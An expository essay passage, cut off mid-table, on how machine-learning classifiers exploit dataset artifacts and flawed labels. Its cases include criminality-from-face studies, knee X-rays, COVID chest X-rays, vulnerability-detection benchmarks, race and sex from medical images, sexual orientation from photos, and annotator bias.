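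*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, proposes that the facial differences Wu and Zhang reported between criminals and non-criminals may have come from smiling. Wu and Zhang had reported that the criminals had a more curved upper lip and a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. Smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, which widens that angle. People usually choose a flattering picture for a company website, but nobody chooses a police photo of a suspect for that reason. The critics had only six sample photos and some composite faces to examine, but in those the non-criminals appeared to be smiling slightly and the criminals frowning.

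Wu and Zhang replied in a letter that Calling Bullshit published with the case study. They said they had controlled for smiles but not for fainter expressions, and they thought the non-criminals looked relaxed rather than smiling. This does little to support the result, since whether a face looks relaxed may also depend on the occasion of the photo. They also said they could not control for socioeconomic status, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they could. They conceded that treating a court conviction as the ground truth was "a serious oversight on our part."

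Even if a classifier kept its accuracy outside the dataset, most of the men it flagged would not be criminals. If one man in a hundred were a criminal and the classifier misclassified 10.5% of both criminals and non-criminals, then among 10,000 men it would flag about 90 criminals and 1,040 others. Only about 8% of the flagged men would be criminals. In reply to their critics, Wu and Zhang did their own base-rate calculation and got 4.39%.

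### Telling two datasets apart

In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy on the same task with 10,000 images. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) examined how Hashemi and Hall had built the dataset in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. The images in the two classes had been produced in very different ways, but they looked comparable because all of them were greyscale and 128 by 128 pixels by the time Hashemi and Hall trained their network.

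| | "Criminal" images | "Non-criminal" images |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One US government collection of mugshots | Five face datasets |
| Subject in front of the camera | A printed photograph | A live person |
| Camera | One model | Various |
| Original file format | PNG, which keeps every pixel | JPG, which discards some detail |
| Original colour | Greyscale | Colour |
| Women | 204 of 5,000 | 1,273 of 5,000 |

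The last row alone is a usable proxy. Labeling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would be right for about 61% of these images. The other rows are stronger proxies because they separate the classes completely or almost completely. Forensic analysts can often identify a camera from the noise pattern its sensor leaves in a picture, and neural networks can learn to do this too.

Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the images came from different sources and wrote that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. They later retracted the paper because they had not sought ethics committee approval, so the retraction does not show what their network learned.

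Bowyer and colleagues tested how accurately a classifier could identify which source an image came from. They took 1,721 images from the same mugshot collection and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition dataset. They reduced each image to a summary of its edge directions and trained a support vector machine, a much simpler model than a deep network, on 60% of the images. It told the two datasets apart with 95.86% accuracy on the remaining 40%.

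They then ran the classifier on 689 images from a third dataset, FERET. They expected almost none of the people in it to have a criminal conviction, so a model that detected criminality should have flagged hardly any, but the classifier called 63% of them criminal. The experiment shows that a network could get very close to 97% accuracy without learning anything about crime, though it doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the same cues.

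A proxy can arise from a shared source as well as from different sources. KinFaceW-II, a popular dataset for research on recognising relatives, contains pairs of parents and children, and its makers cropped both faces in each pair from a single photograph. Lopez and colleagues ignored the faces and measured how similar the colours of the two crops were. Bowyer and colleagues report that this method beat a number of published algorithms for detecting kinship.

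Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals reject any such paper where the label and the source of the images match perfectly. They recommend that anyone who still wants to study criminality from faces compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people from the same group photo. Research on human judges suggests what better matching might do. In one experiment, people could tell criminals from non-criminals, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others showed students on a campus. In a later experiment that used photos from a single source, accuracy was low but above chance. Its author concluded that things other than the face probably influenced people's decisions.

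### Arrests, convictions and crimes

Even if the photos were perfectly matched, the recorded labels could be wrong. US police take mugshots of people they arrest, who may be innocent. Bowyer and colleagues searched the documentation of the mugshot collection for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. A conviction is better evidence, but about 95% of US convictions come from plea deals, and 15% of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty. The "non-criminal" labels may also be wrong, since nobody can check that every man on a company website has never committed a crime.

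The legal scholar Pasquale (2018), in *When Machine Learning Is Facially Invalid*, points out that photos of prisoners represent only the criminals whom the authorities caught, jailed and photographed. Appearance may affect who is in this group. The critics at Calling Bullshit cite evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If so, a face could predict conviction without predicting crime. Prison may also change people's faces by ageing them or leaving them with a broken nose. Pasquale compares predicting imprisonment from such features to inferring a broken bone from a plaster cast.

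A perfect record would remove these faults, but Bowyer and colleagues describe a problem that would remain. They imagine five photos of one person. Photo A was taken before the person ever thought of committing a crime, B after the decision to commit one, C after the act, D in prison and E after release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals and that their faces show it. If the label starts at B, forming an intention must change the face. If it starts at C, the crime itself must change the face, yet B and C might be taken only a day apart and look identical. The same input would then have two different correct labels. The correct label can also depend on which law applies, which the photo doesn't show. Marijuana use, for example, is an offence under US federal law, but many states have legalised or decriminalised it.

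This argument rules out a classifier that is right about everyone, but not a weak statistical association. Bowyer and colleagues mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can affect both facial features and behaviour, but the vast majority of criminals have no such condition. Such associations could not plausibly produce an accuracy of 90% or 97%, whereas differences between photo collections easily could.

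The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime (Covington, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). The ban has applied since February 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

Artifacts can also arise within a single, carefully run medical study. In a Scientific Reports paper, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a standard image network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. They chose these labels because a knee should not reveal either. They had over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US government, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

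The models achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. For the beer model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who avoids beer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A model that scores patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1. The beer model therefore ranked 73% of such pairs correctly, which doesn't mean it was right about 73% of patients.

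One possible explanation is that the X-rays came from several clinics. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a network could identify the clinical centre that produced a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes also differed significantly between centres, so recognising the centre could help a model predict facts about the patient.

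A model could reach the beer model's AUC of 0.73 by recognising only the centre and learning nothing from the knee. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are two centres of equal size, and 73% of patients avoid beer at one and 27% at the other. The model gives a high score to everyone at the first centre and a low score to everyone at the second. For a random pair of one patient who avoids beer and one who doesn't, the probability that the scores are in the right order is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. The probability of a tie is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.39. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.73.

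Hill and colleagues linked their models' performance to several confounding variables, which they could not simply remove by processing the images. These variables included the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the clinical site, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. When the researchers removed the influence of some variables, the models used other patterns instead. Hill, quoted in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, called this "pernicious" because blocking one cue leads a model to learn another it had previously ignored.

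One would expect this if an image contains many weak cues to its origin. Suppose there are two centres and 25 independent cues, each of which points to the right centre 60% of the time. A majority vote among the cues is right about 85% of the time, and removing four of them only lowers this to about 83%.

The models could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues caution that a model that can learn a variable doesn't necessarily use it for a different task, so the year is only a possible explanation for the beer result. A proxy can also come from the patient rather than the equipment. If a knee X-ray reveals a patient's sex, and men and women in the study drink different amounts of beer, a model could use sex as a proxy. That association might well persist at a new hospital, but one based on the X-ray machine probably would not.

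### COVID-19: a real signal with shortcuts around it

Chest X-rays contain some evidence of COVID-19, because the disease can visibly affect the lungs. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from these images. Many had trained their networks on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. They took 408 positive images from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online material, and over 112,000 negative images from a single US hospital.

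Their networks performed well on held-out images from these two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop, but it occurred in simpler models too, and in models they tested with a stricter label, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

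To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used maps of the image regions that most affected the output. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the two sources. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. Adding the style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two sources were positioned differently in front of the machine.

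DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and the reverse. It altered the lungs in ways that match what radiologists look for, so a network can learn real signs of the disease from these images. But it also altered the letters and borders. The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

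Collecting both classes from the same region did not fix the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained another set of networks on the Valencian X-rays, where the positive and negative images came from different collections by the same research team. These networks also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on the earlier dataset of published figures and American X-rays. Testing a model at a new hospital can also fail to reveal shortcuts that exist there. For instance, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so a model that used sex as a proxy might keep its score wherever men and women had different infection rates.

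A 2023 follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used classifiers that each detect one shortcut. They showed that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Valencian project that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive cases. Positive and negative images within the BIMCV dataset can match in sharpness and contrast even if its positive images differ from negative images collected elsewhere.

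Medical images can also show the consequences of a diagnosis, like the plaster cast in Pasquale's comparison. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat this condition, so an image with a drain often shows a patient they have already diagnosed. A model that relies on drains could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

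### Vulnerable functions without the rest of the program

The context missing from a photo of a face or an X-ray is hard to obtain, but in software it is often in another file. A program consists of *functions*, named blocks of code that call one another, and security researchers want models to find those that attackers could exploit. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on this task from leading conferences and journals. In 88% of them, a model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable using only that function's code.

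In one of their examples, a function divides a number by an argument called num_splits. If num_splits is zero, the program crashes. Whether that can happen depends on the code that calls the function, which may check the value first. The same function could therefore be vulnerable in one program and safe in another.

To find out how common this is, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours independently examining all 300, along with the changes that had fixed the supposed flaws. They found that only 151 functions really were vulnerable. They judged that establishing the vulnerability required information from outside the function in all 151 cases, usually how other functions behaved or what values the arguments could take. They agreed on this second judgment for 98% of the functions.

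If even 2% of the vulnerable functions in these datasets could be identified as vulnerable from their own code alone, a random sample of 151 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The true share is therefore probably very small, at least for these datasets, which are mainly C code.

Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labeled "secure" and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82, so a function's code usually doesn't determine the "secure" label either.

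The original labels were also poor because of how the datasets' makers collected them. They looked for changes that fixed a security flaw and labeled every function those changes touched as vulnerable. But a fix may, for example, add an argument to one function, which requires a small edit to every function that calls it, and those functions are then labeled vulnerable too. The label therefore means "a presumed security fix changed this function". In the sample from BigVul, one of the most widely used datasets, only 39 of 100 functions labeled vulnerable actually were.

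### What word counts can predict

Published models nevertheless scored well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues built a *blind baseline*, a simple model denied the information the task is supposed to require. It received only how often each word occurred in a function, not the order of the words or the structure of the code. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

They measured performance mainly with the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged functions that are labeled "vulnerable", and recall is the share of functions labeled "vulnerable" that the model flags. A model that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of functions labeled "vulnerable", so its F1 depends heavily on how common that label is. The third column below gives the F1 of such a model, assuming that the label is as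 common in the test functions as in the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Labels that are "vulnerable" | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | F1 of the leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The result is clearest on BigVul, where word counts raise F1 from 0.09 to 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the leading model. Going by the sample, an expert who had the whole program and flagged exactly the truly vulnerable functions would match only about 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels, because the rest are errors. Even with no false alarms, the expert's F1 would be about 2 × 0.39 / 1.39, or 0.56. The leading model can only have reached 0.96 by learning to predict the recorded labels, including the errors.

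On Devign, word counts gave an F1 of 0.62 and the leading model 0.68, but flagging every function as vulnerable would score slightly higher than word counts. Accuracy is more informative here because the two labels are almost equally common. Word counts reached 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for the leading model and about 52% for always answering "secure". So word counts predict Devign's labels to some extent, and the leading model does only a little better.

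DiverseVul is the exception, since word counts did no better there than flagging everything, while the leading model reached 0.48. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may contain fewer features for a model to exploit, but they don't consider this proven. The leading model's score could come from proxies that depend on word order, which word counts ignore. It could also come from a legitimate but incomplete signal. A function that copies data without checking its length becomes vulnerable if even one caller also fails to check it, whereas some functions are hard to misuse in any program. A model could learn this difference in risk from the function's code alone, even though that code doesn't show which risky functions have such a caller. Neither the manual review nor the word counts can show how much of the 0.48 comes from each source.

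Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the high scores, but acknowledge elsewhere that they have not proved that the leading models use them. Their explanation is very convincing for BigVul, but it is still a hypothesis for DiverseVul.

They propose giving models the surrounding program, or having them state the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, so that someone could compare those conditions with the real program. More context alone would not fix the benchmarks, because a model could still ignore it and score well from the words in the function.

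### Comparing a function with its own repair

A stricter test pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. The two versions share most of their words, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising the project or the topic of the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave such tests to 68 language models, including seven available through APIs, which they tested on six sets of pairs.

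Across the 42 combinations of those seven models and six sets, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven on the largest set, at 0.67, but it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% right. A program that flagged every function would also have an F1 of 0.67 and would get no pairs right.

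Grok 4.3, the best of the seven on that set, could tell the versions apart to some extent. It got 25% of pairs right and only 4% backwards, flagging the repaired version and clearing the vulnerable one. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% right and 25% backwards. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between right and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 68, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than independent judgments would, which suggests that they responded mainly to the text the versions share.

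Cichoń and Dmitruk argue that the function's text does contain usable information, although Risse and colleagues' manual review would suggest otherwise. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. In six models whose written verdicts ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in only 50% to 57% of pairs, a probe did so in 81% to 82%.

However, the pairs also have a collection artifact, because repairs usually add code. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would be more accurate than the probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk checked for this with 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probes still ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a baseline that used word frequencies. But on 125 pairs where the repair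 had removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to chance.

The probes therefore seem to detect the kind of code that repairs add, not only the code's length. When one of two versions must be vulnerable, an extra check is a good clue to which one it is. But a single function without the check may still be safe, because the code that calls it may do the checking.

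## When a surprising prediction reflects a real signal

A surprisingly high score may mean that the model has found a proxy, but it may also mean that people underestimated how much the input reveals. The knee X-ray study worked as a warning because everyone is confident that a knee does not reveal whether someone drinks beer. Experts have been just as confident about other inputs and been wrong. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's, yet a neural network can usually do it from one photograph.

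Arguments about surprising scores tend to mix three claims. The weakest is that the label is statistically predictable in one sample, which a good held-out score can show. A stronger claim is that the prediction still holds when the population and photographic conditions change, and testing that requires data from another source. The strongest is that the input determines an individual's label, which a single pair of people with the same input and different labels would refute.

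### Sex from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues trained a network on almost 1.8 million retinal photographs and predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that the network ranked a man and a woman correctly in 97% of pairs. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the task without writing any code. They gave an automated Google service about 174,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and got an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

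They then tried the model on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a newer camera and had older, sicker patients. Accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small central area of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was correct for 69.4% of them and 85.4% of the others. Both groups came from the same hospital, and foveal disease was no more common in one sex than the other, so a difference between clinics cannot explain the gap. The gap would make sense if the model relies partly on the fovea, although the model might also be less accurate on diseased eyes simply because they look unusual.

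Part of the signal is ordinary anatomy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults by combining known features, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, which was more oval in women. Researchers have not agreed on what accounts for the networks' higher AUC of 0.97. Images that capture more of the same tissue do improve prediction. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans among patients with a mixture of conditions.

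So the prediction still works on new patients and new equipment, though less accurately. It is wrong for roughly one in seven UK Biobank volunteers.

### Recorded race from X-rays

The result for race is stranger, because radiologists generally believe they cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99. When they tested a network trained on one collection on the other two, the AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.98.

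They then looked for a simple proxy by giving models the suspected information without the image, or the image without the suspected information.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | about 0.95 |

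Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also kept their performance. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes a test that cut each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made almost no difference. A network that saw only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88, while one that saw only the middle square of the bottom row reached 0.60. Lettering in one corner, which misled the COVID-19 models, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Filtering out everything but fine texture left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, but the networks still predicted race from them.

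These controls are good, but they rule out less than they seem to. A chest X-ray shows a person's build in far more detail than body-mass index does, so build may still contribute to the predictions even though body-mass index alone predicts poorly. One control, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, also produced a large drop in AUC, to 0.75. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

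Later work points to the way hospitals take X-rays as a possible source of the signal. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reduced each image to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. Those percentages alone separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.77. Shades of grey depend on the exposure as well as the patient's tissue. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study by Lotter that found technical parameters, such as the X-ray's view, to be major contributors.

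In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and attribute race prediction largely to non-biological causes. They used an AI system that describes differences between two sets of images, and it picked out details such as where catheters and breathing tubes ended. This evidence is thin because the race classifier was only about 75% accurate, the system's top answer was right in 47% of cases on their own benchmark, and its list for White patients also included hernias and overinflated lungs.

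An X-ray can't strictly determine a patient's self-reported race, whatever the source of the signal. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct and use patients' own descriptions of themselves as labels, so two people with indistinguishable chest X-rays could have different labels. Even so, the irreducible error must be very low in these collections.

As with the year of a knee X-ray, a model that can learn race may not use it for another task. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze it, and predicted race from its internal features with an AUC of only 0.64. They also describe work by Glocker and colleagues in which diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training added little information about race. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC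 for race from 0.62 to 0.59 at a second hospital and barely reduced diagnostic performance.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

People usually choose how they look in photographs of their faces and which ones to post. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website, all of white users. From one photograph per person, their classifier distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.81 and gay from straight women with an AUC of 0.71. Human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54. With five photographs per person, the classifier reached 0.91 and 0.83.

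Most of the disagreement is about why the predictions work. Wang and Kosinski also trained a model only on the positions of facial landmarks, and found that the outline of the face alone gave scores of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Because people cannot easily change the outline of their face, Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

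In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied that grooming, pose and choice of photograph could produce the same result. In the composite faces from the original study, the average straight woman seems to wear eyeshadow, and both gay composites are more likely to show glasses. Camera angle also changes the outline of a face. A shot from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, so a habit of holding the phone lower would look like a difference in bone structure. To show how much lifestyle could explain, they surveyed people about their habits and grooming. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's orientation with an AUC of 0.70, about as well as the network did from a face.

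Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, tested both sides with 20,910 new dating photographs that were not limited to one race or country.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 68% | 77% |
| Facial landmarks only | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred photograph | 63% | 72% |

The prediction held in a new sample, and Wang and Kosinski list the study as a successful replication. Some of the critics' explanations were not well supported. Head angle was unrelated to sexual orientation in these photographs, and the models still predicted orientation when Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. Their predictions also did not change when the critics varied their own make-up, glasses and pose in a few portraits.

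But the blurred photographs are a problem for the hormone theory. They contain little more than the main colours of the face and its immediate background, yet models predicted orientation from them as well as from the landmarks. Women were also easier to classify than men, the reverse of the original result. This might not mean much, because the two samples differ in many ways, but a fixed difference in facial structure would more naturally make the same sex easier to classify in both. Leuner leaves open how much of the signal comes from face shape and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. Another set of dating photographs couldn't answer that, because dating site users choose their own pictures.

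### Politics and personality

Research on political orientation has gone further by removing the choice of photograph. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) used pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative, an algorithm correctly picked out the conservative 72% of the time, and 69% of the time when both had the same age, gender and ethnicity. Human judges were right 55% of the time.

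Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) then photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and without make-up, jewellery or facial hair. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated at 0.22 with scores on a political questionnaire. Human raters did about equally well, at 0.21. When the researchers applied the laboratory model to ordinary pictures of 3,401 politicians from three countries, the correlation was about 0.13.

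If both quantities follow bell curves, a prediction with correlation r ranks a random pair of people correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 57% for a correlation of 0.22 and 54% for 0.13. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier 69%, which came from a much larger training set and people with clear political labels. Still, the drop suggests that much of the original signal came from how people present themselves. The remaining signal seems real but weak, and it need not be innate, since weight and sun exposure also change a face.

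*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) estimated five personality traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates. The estimates predicted the graduates' school rank, pay and later careers. This suggests the photographs contain something relevant to careers, but it may not be personality. Recruiters also see faces and may favour some of them, and a graduate with a good job may pay for a better portrait. The underlying method came from Kachur and colleagues, whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with people's own questionnaire answers, which corresponds to ordering 58% of pairs of people correctly on a trait.

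### From a group difference to a verdict on one person

Even if Wang and Kosinski's AUC of 0.81 for men held everywhere and didn't depend on grooming, it wouldn't let anyone reliably identify gay men from a photograph. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means that their averages are 1.24 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 73% of each group correctly.

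If half the men in a test are gay, 73% of the "gay" predictions are correct. A second example is a group of 10,000 men, 5% of whom are gay.

| | Gay men | Straight men |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 500 | 9,500 |
| Labelled "gay" | 366 | 2,540 |

Only 366 of the 2,906 men labelled "gay" are gay, or about 13%. The correlation is real, since a man with this label is two and a half times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. But most men with the label are straight, even with five photographs per man, where the AUC was 0.91 and the same calculation gives about 20%. Calling every man straight would be right 95% of the time.

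A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because it misses nearly all the gay men. Before anyone sees the photograph, the odds that a man is gay are 1 to 19, so by Bayes' rule "gay" is the likelier answer only if his score is more than 19 times as common among gay men as among straight men. With these bell curves, only 20 of the 500 gay men score that high, along with 13 straight men. Leuner describes a proposal by Gelman and colleagues to add a third verdict for uncertain cases. Nearly every gay man here would fall into that category.

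People make this mistake without a computer. In a study by Olivola and Todorov, which Leuner also describes, people assumed that 90% of the population was heterosexual but guessed "heterosexual" only 60% of the time when judging photographs.

### Photographs that could settle the argument

Bowyer and colleagues proposed that research on criminality compare lookalikes from one group photograph, or identical twins. Both designs would be useful here. Two people in the same photograph share the camera, lighting, occasion and file format, so none of these can predict the label. Their glasses, make-up and hairstyles can still differ, so success on such pairs would be good evidence that the source of the images doesn't explain the prediction, but it wouldn't rule out grooming.

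Identical twins have the same age and nearly the same genes, and they usually grew up together. If a model could pick out the gay twin from matched photographs, inherited face shape could not be the reason. If it failed, faces might contain no signal, or the signal might lie in what twins share. But a single pair of twins with different orientations and indistinguishable photographs would refute the strongest of the three claims.

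For either design, Bowyer and colleagues also recommend that someone other than the researchers hold the test images and limit the number of attempts, because researchers can otherwise keep adjusting a model until its test score looks good.

For sexual orientation, the most informative next step would be to photograph people under the laboratory conditions used in the political study, and then test the model on people in another country. If the AUC fell to nearly 0.5, Wang and Kosinski would have little reason to still believe in a difference in facial structure. If it stayed near 0.8, the critics would have to give up grooming and pose as the main explanation, though hormones would still be only one candidate among several. For race in X-rays, the equivalent test would match patients on machine, view, exposure and the presence of tubes. If the AUC stayed above 0.95, that would suggest the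 signal comes from the body. If it fell towards 0.65, the AUC for age, sex, disease and build combined, that would suggest the signal comes from how hospitals take the pictures.

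## When the label is an annotator's guess

The patients in the X-ray collections described their own race, so each label came from someone who knew the answer. For many datasets, no such person was available, so the labels come from *annotators*, usually paid strangers who look at each case and pick a value from a list. An annotator who sees only the input and the model both lack the context that determines the label, but the annotator still has to choose one. The annotator therefore guesses from a stereotype, a default assumption or a surface cue such as an exclamation mark, and the model learns to predict that guess.

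Let x be the input, h the hidden context and a the annotator. The construct has value c(x, h), while the recorded label, ℓ(x, h, a), can also depend on the annotator. A customer who labels their own message about the parcel knows h, but a stranger doesn't, so a stranger's label is ℓ(x, a). An honest customer and a liar who send the same sentence then have the same chance of getting the label "deceptive". With squared loss, the model's best output is still the average label for the input, but that average now reflects annotators' opinions and may be far from η, the share of these customers who are honest.

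### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Dataset makers usually collect several labels for each case and take the average or the majority vote. Suppose again that 70 of the 100 customers are honest, but that the sentence sounds like an excuse to 60% of readers. A new panel of readers votes on each message.

| Readers per panel | Messages labelled "deceptive" | Chance that two panels agree | Labels that are correct |
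|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 46% |
| 11 | 75% | 63% | 40% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% | 31% |

Larger panels agree more but are right less often, because voting removes the differences between individual readers and leaves the suspicion that most of them share. If 60% of readers had instead trusted the sentence, the agreement column would be identical and accuracy would rise towards 70%. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the two situations.

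Averaging the labels without a vote has a similar limit. Let C be 1 for an honest customer and 0 for a dishonest one, and let L̄ be the average label from n independent readers, using the same coding. If μ is the share of all readers who would answer "honest" and σ² is the variance of a single reader's answer, then

E[(C − L̄)²] = η(1 − η) + (η − μ)² + σ²/n.

The first term comes from the hidden context, the second from the readers' shared bias and the third from individual noise. In the example, they are 0.21, 0.09 and 0.24/n. Adding readers shrinks only the third term, so the error never falls below 0.30.

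Some common measures of agreement make this harder to notice. Psychologists who collect ratings of faces often report Cronbach's α, a statistic originally meant for test items. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that α rises with the number of raters even if they agree no better with one another. If the scores of n raters have equal variance and the average correlation between pairs of raters is r, then α = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For a modest r of 0.2, ten raters give an α of 0.71 and fifty give 0.93. A high α shows that another large group would produce similar averages, but it doesn't show whether those averages are true.

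### First impressions of faces

People form an impression of a stranger's character within a fraction of a second, and their impressions tend to be similar. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) used over a million such judgments to model more than 30 attributes, including trustworthiness. Their model predicts how raters will judge a photographed face, and they describe its accuracy as close to the raters' own reliability.

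The model predicts viewers' impressions of a face, which the paper's title calls "superficial". It can also generate realistic faces that evoke a chosen impression. Raters would probably agree that a face generated to look trustworthy does look trustworthy, even though there is no real person whose character could confirm their judgment.

For real faces, the review *Understanding trait impressions from faces* concludes that impressions of character have at best limited accuracy. *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* reports some accuracy. In two experiments, men shown pairs of photographs did better than chance at picking the woman who had reported no infidelity. But there were few pairs, and the men showed no accuracy when they rated women one at a time, which is how a dataset would normally record the label.

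### Asking the author

To measure how far annotators' guesses are from the truth, researchers need labels from someone who knows it. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, along with an explanation of the sarcasm. One contributor's sarcastic tweet thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. The contributor explained that the writer had berated them there, which nobody could know from the tweet.

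Three outsiders then judged each of 459 tweets, and the majority decided.

| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
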